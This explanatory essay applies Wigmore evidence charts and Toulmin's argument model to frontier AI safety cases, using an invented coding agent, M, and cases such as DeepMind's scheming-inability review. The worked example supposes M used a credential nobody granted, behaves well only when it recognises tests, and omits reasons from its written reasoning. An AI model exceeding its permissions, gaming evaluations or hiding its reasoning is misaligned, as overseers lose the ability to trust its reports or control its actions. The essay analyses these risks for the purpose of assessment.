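# Legal evidence charting and argumentation theory in AI safety cases

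## What an AI safety case is and why it resembles a case in court

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, railways and the defence industry have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have tried to adapt the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Reviewers then check it, and a board or a regulator decides. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe this sequence in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They stress that the developer must explain why its test results and good practices give enough assurance that the risk is acceptable, because a file of results or a checklist of practices is not a safety case by itself.

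Similarly, a party to a trial has to show the judge and jury how the evidence supports a claim about something they did not witness. In the early twentieth century, the American jurist John Henry Wigmore devised charts that trace each item of trial evidence to the fact in dispute. In 1958, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin analysed the rule, often left unstated, that justifies moving from evidence to a claim.

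### An invented example: the coding agent M

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent, M, a model that writes and runs software on the company's own machines with little supervision. (M and everything about it are invented.) The developer wants its engineers to use M. Its top claim, the final conclusion that everything else in the case has to support, is that M will not take serious unauthorised actions in internal use. Five items of evidence are on the table:

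- E1: in 3,000 test runs, M never took an unauthorised action.
- E2: outside reviewers examined M for three weeks and found nothing serious.
- E3: M's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task, shows no bad intent.
- E4: the developer states that it kept the tests out of M's training.
- E5: once, in internal use, M used a credential that nobody had given it.

E1, E2 and E3 are evidence about how M behaves. E4 matters only because of E1, since a model trained on the tests might pass them and still behave badly elsewhere. E5 counts against the top claim, but how strongly depends on what M did with the credential and what the developer means by "serious".

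### The parts of a case and two ways of drawing them

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a thousand people. The scope specifies the exact system, the setting, how long the case holds and which changes would require a new one. For M, the scope would name the model version, its tools and permissions, and the teams that may use it. If the developer later connected M to the payroll system, the old case would no longer apply.

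Vague terms in a safety case can stop a review before it reaches the evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim concerned "severe harm" in "internal deployment". The reviewers found no definition of severe harm in the case, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether internal deployment meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

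Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. One of them, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), has three kinds of element. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that links evidence to a claim, or links smaller claims (subclaims) to the claim above them.

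Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly invented in the 1990s, has a slightly different set of elements. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, reproduce a small example. At the top stands the claim that a system is acceptably safe to operate. Below it, a strategy states how the author will break that claim up ("argue over hazards"), and a context node beside it holds the list of hazards. Each hazard then gets its own subclaim, that the engineers have mitigated it, with evidence underneath. Drawn the same way, a first attempt at the case for M might look like this:

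- Top claim: M will not take serious unauthorised actions in internal use.
  - Context: this version of M, with these permissions, in these teams, until a stated date.
  - Strategy: argue from M's behaviour in tests, from outside review and from M's reasoning.
    - Subclaim 1: M does not act without authorisation in tests that resemble its real work. Evidence: E1, with E4 to show that the tests were new to M.
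    - Subclaim 2: M has no serious fault that competent outsiders would find in three weeks. Evidence: E2.
    - Subclaim 3: M does not form plans to act without authorisation. Evidence: E3.

A tree of this sort shows only support, and E5 has no place in it unless the author makes one.

In CAE the developer would also have to write down the rule behind each step. The rule linking subclaim 1 to the top claim might be that a model which behaves well in realistic tests will behave well in real use. Buhl and colleagues point out that "argument" in CAE means the single link between a claim and its evidence, whereas they follow GSN and use the word for the whole hierarchy of claims. The link is easy to leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published CAE framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of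 novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Placing E1 directly under the top claim about M would likewise hide the most doubtful step in the case.

### From Windscale to frontier AI

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the 1957 fire at Windscale, a nuclear site in north-west England, after which the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Regulators were then moving from detailed rules towards goals. Under a goal-based regime, the regulator states what an operator must achieve, and the operator, who knows the plant better, must argue that its methods achieve it. According to Buhl and colleagues, rules also failed to push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

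Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. Railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. High-rise housing came last, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. But safety cases can also become paperwork that does little for safety, as the official review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Critics also note, and Habli and colleagues concede, that robust evidence of the method's effectiveness is lacking.

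Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024. That year, Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as "a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm" if a developer deploys it in a particular setting (quoted in Feakins and colleagues). Buhl and colleagues used a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, in which the developer gives an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular form of deployment. This definition doesn't specify a threshold for "safe enough", so whoever writes a safety case has to state and defend one. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing risk from their models.

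Both 2024 definitions refer to deployment, and Feakins and colleagues object to that emphasis. They write that engineers in older industries start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they decommission the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. AI developers have tended to write the argument afterwards, from tests on a finished model. This is partly because of the technology, since Lee and colleagues explain that developers discover a large model's abilities after training rather than engineering them line by line to a specification. AI developers therefore cannot argue from a design as an aircraft maker can. They can still record their choices about training data and methods and argue from those, and to that extent the objection seems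 right.

### Why early cases argued from inability, and why stronger models need more

Buhl and colleagues, following Clymer and colleagues, list four ways to argue that a model's risk is acceptable:

- Inability: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
- Control: safeguards around the model would prevent the harm.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause harm but reliably does not.
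- Deference: other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause harm.

Buhl and colleagues expected the first AI safety cases to rest on inability, mainly because the companies' safety frameworks already centred on tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that can show a model is unable to do something dangerous also avoids the hard problem of determining whether the model would be inclined to do it.

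Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear example. It concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. The case argued that a model could cause severe harm through scheming only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, a grasp of what it is and of the circumstances it is in. It used tests on proxy tasks to support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, and concluded that the model could not cause such harm. Outside reviewers praised how openly the company had set out its reasoning.

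They found the first premise weak. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the loss, without anyone hiding anything. This was an accident, so it does not prove that a scheming model could cause severe harm without stealth, but it does undercut the assumption the premise relies on, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

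Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time. The same reviewers observe that situational awareness, and some of the skills that underlie stealth, also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to build abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold. Once a model has them, the second premise is false and the argument fails. The developer must then show that its safeguards would hold or that the model can be trusted.

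M is already past that point, because it can run code on company machines and E5 shows that it can use a credential outside its permissions. E1, E2 and E3 belong to an argument from trustworthiness, which has to show that conclusions from tests also hold in real work. That is harder to defend if M has test awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested, because M may then behave differently under test. The developer would need different evidence for an argument from control, such as trials in which a monitoring system caught M in deliberate attempts at misuse, and none of the five items supplies it. An argument from deference mostly shifts the question to another AI system, since the system that vouches for M needs a case of its own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists some developers' stated plan to have AI "solve"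 AI safety as one reason decision-makers struggle to understand what they are approving.

### Practice in late 2026

The most ambitious recent proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for scoring well on tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company does not yet claim to meet this standard, and it doubts that AI cases can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. Under the proposal, developers would make the safety argument during training instead of waiting until release, which goes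 some way towards what Feakins and colleagues ask for.

The Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. The documentation covers alignment training (training meant to give the model the intended aims), containment in a sealed-off computing environment, and live monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team must answer. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

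OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect when it published them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company decided that same month against releasing its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out safeguards stage by stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, as M is. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter written after OpenAI dismissed all three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program.

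Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and the outside evaluator METR has reviewed some of them. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in the forum comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This is close to a safety case, though the policy doesn't call it one. Google DeepMind has publicly gone further with its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the outside reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used it to decide on deployment or whether it was exploratory research. Regulation also encourages this kind of argument without requiring a full safety case. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a 2025 European Commission framework requires companies to give their reasons for going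 ahead with a deployment.

### The comparison with a trial

In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared assurance cases to legal cases. Assurance cases are a wider class than safety cases and also cover properties such as reliability and security. They observed that the basic elements of a legal case are evidence, such as witnesses, fingerprints or DNA, and the attorneys' argument about why the jury should believe that the evidence supports, or fails to support, the claim that the defendant is guilty. An assurance case likewise combines evidence, such as test results, with an argument that connects it to the property in question.

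In common-law countries, a trial has two opposing parties, a prosecutor and a defendant in a criminal trial or a claimant and a defendant in a civil one. Each may call witnesses, produce documents and objects, and question the other side's witnesses. The fact-finder, a jury or a judge sitting alone, decides what happened. The evidence seldom removes all doubt, so the law settles in advance how to handle what remains. The burden of proof is a party's duty to produce evidence and persuade the fact-finder, and the party that bears it loses if the fact-finder remains unsure. The standard of proof is how strongly a party must support a claim before the fact-finder may accept it, and it is higher in a criminal trial ("beyond reasonable doubt") than in most civil ones.

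Much of this applies to M. The developer is the party making the claim, and the top claim is the fact it has to prove. E4 is close to testimony because whoever hears it has only the developer's word for it. The fact-finder is whoever accepts or rejects the case, perhaps the company's board, and needs more than the documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists four things a decision-maker has to understand: the decision itself, how others have framed it, the system in its context, and the justification for calling the system safe enough.

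The developer bears the burden of proof, since Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. The accused in a criminal trial may stay silent and go free if the prosecutor's evidence falls short. M does not have this protection, and a developer that presents nothing has failed to make its case. The standard of proof is less settled, and someone has to choose it before anyone can say whether 3,000 clean test runs are enough.

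The biggest difference between a safety case and a trial is that a trial has an opposing party. Goodenough and colleagues noted that a court may have to work out which of several suspects robbed a bank, whereas the author of an assurance case starts from a single claim and gathers support for it. They concluded that assurance cases need not deal with the interplay of argument and counter-argument, although their method has the author look for reasons to doubt the claim (defeaters). That conclusion is hard to accept for M. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could have produced E1 and E2 just as a trustworthy one would, and the developer has little incentive to press this point or dwell on E5. OpenAI's dissent report partly fills the role of an opponent, though its author works for the same company as the people whose argument it attacks.

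## Wigmore's method for charting a mass of evidence

Wigmore devised his charts to help lawyers preparing for trial work out what both sides' evidence proves. He was already the leading American authority on the law of evidence, which in his day consisted mostly of rules for deciding what a jury may hear. A judge could look up whether a witness may repeat what someone else said, for example, but there were no comparable rules for working out what forty witnesses and a bloodstained coat prove together.

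In 1913 Wigmore published an article and a textbook of over a thousand pages, *The Principles of Judicial Proof*, on this neglected half of the subject. *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, a 2014 guide by Roberts and Aitken for the Royal Statistical Society, quotes him calling the rules of admissibility "merely a preliminary aid to the main activity", which was persuading the jury of a correct conclusion. He turned to diagrams because people cannot hold many facts in mind at once. With every fact on paper, they can look at them side by side before reaching a single conclusion.

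A Wigmore chart records how a person actually reasons from the evidence, so that they can check each step. Wigmore did not think a chart could prove its conclusion right. According to *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000), he believed that logicians had not yet found laws that settle what a jury ought to believe, and he doubted that they ever would.

### The notation

A Wigmore chart has two parts. The key list is a numbered list of short statements. The diagram contains only the numbers, each inside a shape:

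- A square stands for testimony, meaning the fact that a witness said something.
- A circle stands for any other fact.
- A triangle lying on its side stands for an explanation that would weaken a step in the argument, or for a reply to such an explanation.

The square is useful because it separates a witness's testimony from the fact it is offered to prove. If a neighbour testifies that she saw the accused on the stairs, her testimony goes in a square and his presence on the stairs goes in a circle above it. The line between them marks the inference from one to the other, where the jury has to ask whether she was lying or mistaken.

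The fact to be proved is at the top of the chart, and upward arrows run from evidence to whatever it supports. Objections go to the left of the statement they attack, and answers to them go to the right. A reader can therefore find unanswered objections by looking for triangles on the left that have no partner on the right. An upward arrow with a small circle on it marks evidence that contradicts a statement outright.

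Wigmore thought that an opponent has only three ways to respond to a fact. According to Roberts and Aitken, the opponent can accept the fact and explain it (the accused did stab the victim, but in self-defence), deny it (he was somewhere else), or bring in new facts that support a rival account (he has never owned a gun, so he cannot have fired one).

The remaining symbols record strength and belief. The person drawing the chart doubles an arrowhead to mark a strong step and puts a question mark beside a weak one. Dots inside a shape show belief in the statement, small open circles show disbelief, and a question mark shows doubt. Other marks show which side produced the evidence and which side it helps. Roberts and Aitken count twenty-two symbols for strength alone. All of them record the impressions of the person drawing the chart, and Wigmore gave no procedure for calculating one impression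 from another.

### The motive in Commonwealth v. Umilian

Wigmore published only two detailed charts, and one of them concerns a murder in Massachusetts. *Commonwealth vs. Franciszek Umilian* (Knowlton, 1901), the opinion of the state's highest court, recounts that Umilian and Casimer Jedrusik worked as labourers on the same farm. Jedrusik disappeared on 31 December 1899. In April 1900 his headless body was found in an unused well a few hundred feet from the barn. Umilian had been convicted of first-degree murder, and the court had to decide whether there was any evidence to justify the verdict.

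Goodwin reproduces the branch of the chart that deals with motive. At its head is statement 8, that Umilian felt a murderous desire for revenge on Jedrusik. Below it is statement 9, the injury that would have caused the feeling: in November, Jedrusik had falsely accused Umilian of planning to commit bigamy. Four further circles support statement 9:

- A priest received a letter saying that Umilian already had a family in the old country (10).
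- Jedrusik wrote the letter, under a false name (12).
- The priest told Umilian about it and for a time refused to marry him (14).
- The letter was untrue (16).

Each circle has a square beneath it for the witnesses. Wigmore was working from a brief report of the appeal, so he noted that there had been witnesses but could not name them.

The objection to statement 8, charted on its left, is that the priest did perform Umilian's wedding in the end, so by late December Umilian would no longer have had a strong wish for revenge (18). Two answers to this objection are charted on the right. Umilian and Jedrusik still saw each other every day, which would have kept the grievance alive (19), and Umilian's wife remained on the farm, so the two men were probably still jealous of each other (20). Both answers are reasons why the anger would have outlasted the wedding, rather than reasons to doubt that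 it took place.

The branch also contains signs of the feeling itself. Umilian made threats (21), and on the day Jedrusik disappeared, Umilian accused him in front of their employer of stealing (23). The objection to 23 is that nothing showed the accusation was false, so it may not have been malicious (25). The branch contains no answer to this objection.

Wigmore also left a gap unmarked. Jedrusik had used a false name, so the letter could make Umilian hate him only if Umilian knew or guessed who had written it. None of statements 8 to 25 covers this. The threats are some evidence that he did know, but a defence lawyer could have challenged this. Roberts and Aitken similarly complain that Wigmore often presents a chain of several inferences as a single step in both of his examples.

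### The simplified modern method

The version now taught comes from *Analysis of Evidence*, a textbook by two law professors, Anderson and Twining, and Schum, a specialist in inference with a background in engineering and intelligence analysis. This version needs about ten symbols. It drops the marks for strength, partly because a guess drawn as a symbol can come to look like an established fact. It also doesn't need separate symbols for each side if the person drawing the chart always puts the prosecution's argument vertically and the defence's replies horizontally.

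Modern charts keep Wigmore's squares for testimony and his idea of marking where each line of argument may properly stop. A line may end in evidence that the fact-finder has seen or heard directly, or in a fact so well known that the judge accepts it without proof. In modern charts, it may also end in an assumption, marked "A", or in a generalisation from common experience. Wigmore himself almost never wrote such generalisations down.

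The method has seven steps, which Roberts and Aitken illustrate with murder cases:

1. *Clarify the standpoint.* The charter notes who they are, what stage the case has reached, what information they can get and what they want the chart for. A detective still looking for suspects needs a different chart from an appeal judge.
2. *State the top claim exactly.* "A murdered V" is a different claim from "admissible evidence proves that A murdered V". If A's truthful confession came from torture, the first could be true and the second false.
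3. *Break the top claim into the claims just below it.* For murder there are four: V is dead, A caused the death, A did so intentionally, and A had no lawful justification or excuse. The prosecution needs all four.
4. *State the main theories of the case.* A theory says briefly who did what, and why that proves or defeats the charge. The charter begins with the strongest theory on each side, because an attempt to list every possible inference from every item of evidence would never end.
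5. *Record the evidence that bears on those theories.* Each entry in the key list should make one simple statement.
6. *Draw the chart and revise the key list together.* Trying to place a statement often shows that it needs rewording, or that another statement is missing.
7. *Check and finish.* Read downwards, each link should make sense with the word "because", and read upwards with "therefore". If "and then" fits better, the charter has told a story instead of giving an argument.

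The last step also reveals any inference with no evidence beneath it, which Roberts and Aitken describe as "floating in mid-air". In practice, the steps do not always run in order, because a charter who finds a gap at step six may have to return to step four with a new theory.

### A chart for agent M

Suppose the standpoint is that of an adviser whom the company's board has asked to check the developer's case for M before more engineers use it. The adviser has the five items of evidence and can ask for more.

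The top claim about M is a prediction, and no statute lists its elements as the law of murder does, so the adviser has to break it up by logic. The claim would be true if M always stayed within its permissions, or if it sometimes exceeded them without doing serious harm. The developer has to establish only one of these, whereas a prosecutor has to establish all four elements of murder.

The developer's theory is that M respects its permissions. The strongest opposing theory is that M behaves well when it recognises a test and less well in ordinary work. With both in mind, the adviser writes this key list:

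1. M will not take serious unauthorised actions in internal use (top claim).
2. M will stay within its permissions in internal use.
3. If M exceeds its permissions, it will do no serious harm.
4. M took no unauthorised action in 3,000 test runs (E1).
5. M behaved well in those runs because its training had included the tests.
6. M's training had not included the tests.
7. The developer states that it kept the tests out of training (E4).
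8. M behaved well in those runs because it recognised them as tests.
9. M once used a credential that nobody had given it (E5).
10. Outside reviewers examined M for three weeks and found nothing serious (E2).
11. The reviewers missed a serious fault.
12. M could have done serious harm with the credential.
13. M's written reasoning shows no bad intent (E3).
14. M has no bad intent.
15. M's written reasoning leaves out some of its reasons.

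Statements 7 and 10 go in squares, because they report what someone has said. A stricter charter would add a square under 4 as well, since the board knows about the test runs only from the developer. The upward arrows run from 2 and 3 to 1, from 4 to 2, from 10 to 3, and from 13 to 14. The horizontal part of the chart looks like this:

| Where the objection applies | Objection (left) | Answer (right) |
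|---|---|---|
| Step from 4 to 2 | 5: the tests were in M's training | 6, which rests on 7 |
| Step from 4 to 2 | 8: M recognised the tests | None |
| Claim 2 | 9: M used the credential | None |
| Step from 10 to 3 | 11: the reviewers missed something | None |
| Claim 3 | 12: the credential could have done serious harm | None |
| Step from 13 to 14 | 15: the written reasoning is incomplete | None |

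A plain list of results shows four items in M's favour and one against, but the chart looks worse for M. E1, backed by E4, supports claim 2, that M will stay within its permissions, but E5 is a case of M exceeding them. One past lapse doesn't refute a prediction, and the developer may have fixed the cause, but none of the five items is evidence of a fix. Without such evidence, the board can hardly accept claim 2 as it stands.

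The developer then has to rely on claim 3, that any lapse will be harmless. The only support for claim 3 is the three-week review, and "found nothing serious" could mean either that the reviewers saw no lapses or that they saw several and judged them minor. Only in the second case would the board have direct evidence of how bad M's lapses are. The adviser would want to ask the reviewers which they meant and the developer what the credential gave access to, and neither question is obvious from the list of results.

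E3 does not reach the top claim. It supports statement 14, which is about M's intentions, but claims 2 and 3 are about what M does, and an agent can take a credential just to finish its task. Someone else charting the evidence might draw a faint arrow from 14 to 2, since bad intent is one possible cause of unauthorised actions. That would be reasonable, but the developer should have to state that E3 is meant to support claim 2 in this way. In the goal-structured diagram in the previous section, E3 looked as well placed as E1.

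Five of the six objections have no answer, and the sixth is answered only by the developer's word. Most of the objections are mere possibilities, and only statement 9 records something that happened, so the number of unanswered objections does not measure the strength of the case. The chart also has no rule for how much evidence an objection needs before the developer must answer it.

### How large charts grow, and why lawyers ignored them

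A charter can raise a doubt about any step in a chart, and answering it adds another step that can be doubted too. Goodwin points out that a determined charter could object to any fact by suggesting that a hidden conspiracy, or Martians, had arranged it. Wigmore wanted a chart to include all the evidence in a case and gave no rule for when to stop. One student's chart was 37 feet long, and Goodwin received another with 613 numbered propositions.

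Roberts and Aitken say that even a chart of only twenty or thirty propositions can make real progress on a problem, while a reasonably full analysis of a decided case takes 250 to 300. They advise charting only the most important parts of the argument and stopping when further work brings little gain. This is sensible, but it leaves those decisions to the person drawing the chart, who may have the most to lose from another objection. For M, for example, the developer would have preferred to stop before statement 8.

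The legal profession took almost no notice of the method. William Twining wrote that Wigmore's book had fallen like a "lead balloon". The method seems to have survived mainly by word of mouth among American intelligence analysts. David Schum found the book in a library basement in the late 1960s, and in the 1980s he, Twining and a few others began to develop the method again. Roberts and Aitken report Twining's estimate that at least 1,500 people have since taken university courses in it, though few if any practising lawyers have become committed users. Anderson and colleagues say students need eight to ten hours of teaching and at least two written exercises to learn the basic approach, and they acknowledge that some teachers of evidence law remain sceptical.

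Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022), in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, tried a simplified version of the method with 15 French magistrates, using the complete files of two real criminal cases. In one, a hotel chambermaid was accused of stealing a watch worth €30,000. She said she had gone back into the guest's room to close a window. A police summary of the security video put her in the room for two minutes, far longer than that would take, but a detailed log elsewhere in the file suggested 18 seconds. Charting the evidence brought the two documents together and made her account plausible. Leclerc and colleagues also found that a chart makes it easier to write the reasons for a judgment, especially an acquittal for lack of evidence.

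The magistrates still thought the method too slow for daily work, since even a simple case could produce more than 100 items. Speed matters less for frontier AI because a developer makes only a few major decisions a year, while a French judge has a queue of cases. A few days of charting would also add little to a lengthy review like that of Google DeepMind's safety case.

A chart built from a case file can also miss gaps in the investigation, because it contains only what investigators put in the file. In the second French case, a stabbing, the police never found the knife and never followed up a neighbour's report of a stranger who got into a green car. Both failures counted heavily with some of the magistrates, but neither appeared on the chart. The notation allows the person drawing the chart to write "nobody found the knife" but doesn't prompt them to do so. This problem applies just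 as much to safety cases, where a chart of M's evidence will include the tests that the developer ran but may well omit the ones it never thought of.

The other problem was bias in choosing and wording the main facts. The researchers' own chart of the stabbing had six main facts pointing to guilt and only one undoubted fact pointing to innocence, even though the appeal court had acquitted the man. One of the six was that he "may have been present" at the attack. A magistrate objected that either he was there or he was not, and that the vaguer wording helped the prosecution. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it is better evidence about the obstacles judges face than about whether charts lead to better decisions.

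### Three diagrams of one knife

Wigmore charts show how an argument fits together, but they do not measure its strength or put events in order, as some other diagrams do. Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of graphical methods*, tested Wigmore charts against two of these other diagrams on evidence from the trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the murder of Meredith Kercher in Perugia in 2007. The court convicted both in 2009, and Italy's supreme court finally cleared them in 2015. Three teams each used a different method to diagram the same list of about fifty items from the first judgment, all related to a kitchen knife from Sollecito's flat.

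The team drawing the Wigmore chart found nothing on the list that bore directly on the claim at the top, that Sollecito's knife had killed Kercher. At most, the evidence could support the claim that the knife was consistent with her wounds, as many other knives would have been. Several items had no bearing even on that. A defence expert had testified that the knife entered the larger wound at least two or three times, but the list included no reason why this mattered. To connect this testimony to anything else, the team had to add the unstated assumption that the real weapon was smaller than Sollecito's knife.

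The second team built a Bayesian network. Each node represents something uncertain, and the arrows usually run from causes to effects. An arrow therefore goes from a fact to the testimony about it, the reverse of Wigmore's direction. Each node has a table of probabilities. For instance, the team supposed that an expert would give a certain opinion with probability 0.9 if the attacker had used a single knife and 0.2 if not, which makes the opinion 4.5 times as likely in the first case. Once every table is filled in, software can calculate the probability of the main claim given all the evidence. The team left most tables empty because they could not find defensible numbers.

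A missing arrow between two witnesses in a Bayesian network means that the network treats their testimony as independent once the facts are fixed, which would be wrong if they had talked to each other beforehand.

The third team drew a chain event graph, in which each path from start to finish is one possible sequence of events. Their graph began with four branches: Sollecito's knife made both wounds, only the larger one, only the smaller one, or neither. Later branches covered questions such as whether someone washed the knife. These graphs can represent sequences that a Wigmore chart cannot, but they quickly become very large, and there is little software for them.

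Dawid and colleagues concluded that Wigmore charts suit lawyers, Bayesian networks suit forensic scientists and chain event graphs suit the police, and that the three work well together. They did not test the diagrams with any of these groups, so the matching is an informed opinion. They also stress that each diagram reflects the thinking of the person who drew it, and their own three diagrams show somewhat different arguments based on the same list.

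All three methods would be of some use in assessing M. A chain event graph would suit E5, where the order of events matters: how M came across the credential, what it did with it, and whether anyone noticed. The Wigmore chart shows the board which evidence bears on which claim. A Bayesian network could in principle also estimate how much 3,000 clean runs should raise confidence in M. That estimate would require, among other numbers, the probability that an untrustworthy M would have passed all 3,000 runs, which E1 to E5 don't provide.

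## Toulmin's warrants: stating why the evidence supports the claim

A Wigmore chart can show that someone inferred claim 2, that M will stay within its permissions, from 3,000 clean test runs, but not the general rule that made the inference seem reasonable. Stephen Toulmin called such rules warrants and made them central to his account of argument.

### The six parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin begins with a person whose assertion is challenged. He calls the assertion the claim. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the person answers with data, the facts offered in support. For example, a prosecutor who claims that Wilkinson broke the Road Traffic Acts can offer as data the testimony of two policemen who timed him at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area.

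The challenger may accept those facts and still ask "How do you get there?" More facts won't help, because the challenger can ask the same question about each of them. The prosecutor has to give a general rule, called the warrant, that permits the step from facts of this kind to a claim of this kind. In this case, the warrant is that a court may convict anyone who drove at more than 30 miles an hour in a built-up area.

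Toulmin compared the distinction between data and warrants to the one between questions of fact and questions of law. He also distinguished "Whenever A, one has found that B", which reports what has happened so far, from "Whenever A, one may take it that B", which permits an inference about the next case. A developer might have a statement of the first kind about its earlier models, but it needs one of the second kind to argue from a model's test results to its behavior in use.

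The remaining parts appear in Toulmin's best-known example, which Verheij (2009) explains in full in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. The warrant is the rule that people born in Bermuda are usually British. "Presumably" is the qualifier, which shows how strongly the speaker asserts the claim. If someone questions the warrant, the speaker can point to the British nationality statutes, which are its backing. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant doesn't apply. Harry's parents might have been foreigners, for instance, or he might have become an American citizen.

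Toulmin distinguished data from facts that only remove a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not foreigners only rules out one exception to this presumption. E4, the developer's statement that it kept the tests out of M's training, plays the same role in the argument based on E1.

### Why Toulmin took the law as his pattern

Toulmin was writing against philosophers who thought that any serious argument could take the form of a strict proof, like those in Euclid's geometry. He thought such arguments were rare outside mathematics. Verheij discusses one of Toulmin's examples, in which someone has checked that all of Jack's sisters have red hair and concludes that Anne, one of the sisters, has red hair. The conclusion is certain only while the speaker has all the sisters in view. Later, Anne may have dyed her hair or gone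 grey, so the speaker can only presume that it is still red. The argument from E1 has the same gap, because the tests are over and the claim is about what M will do next.

Lawyers had long argued carefully without certainty, and they had developed many distinctions for doing so. A trial includes testimony about events, evidence of identification, interpretations of a statute, claims that the statute does not apply, pleas in mitigation and a verdict. Traditional logic has only premises and conclusions, so it would treat both a statute and a policeman's testimony as premises, although a court examines them in different ways. Toulmin concluded that logic in general needed a scheme at least as detailed as the law's.

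Toulmin also held that the standards of good argument vary from field to field. The warrants "a whale will be a mammal", "a Bermudan will be British" and "a Saudi will be a Muslim" have the same form, but the first is backed by a system of biological classification, the second by statutes and the third by statistics. He thought that people learn what counts as good backing in a field by studying how its practitioners argue, and that these standards can improve over time.

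Letting a field set its own standards for warrants is less help when the field has no settled practice. Most everyday arguments use warrants that people already accept, whereas a scientific paper may have to establish one. Toulmin compared this to the difference between travelling on an existing railway and building a new one, a comparison he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. AI developers have been writing safety cases only since 2024, and nobody has yet established when a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. If the field sets its own standards, AI companies could also all come to accept the same weak warrant, so reviewers from outside the industry have to be able to question the warrants as well as the test results.

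### A warrant for E1

In Toulmin's layout, the argument from the test runs looks like this:

- **Claim:** M will stay within its permissions in internal use.
- **Data:** M took no unauthorised action in 3,000 test runs (E1).
- **Warrant:** a model that behaves well in tests like these will generally behave well in use.
- **Backing:** none of the five items supplies any.
- **Qualifier:** the developer has not stated one.
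- **Rebuttals:** M's training included the tests, M recognised them as tests, or its real work differs from them in some way that matters.

The missing qualifier is the easiest part to repair. Suppose the warrant is perfect, so that M treats every task in use exactly as it would a test. If M exceeded its permissions once in every 1,000 tasks on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without a lapse. At that rate, a company that gave M 100,000 tasks a month would see about 100 lapses a month. E1 can therefore support at most the claim that M *rarely* exceeds its permissions, and the developer should say how rarely.

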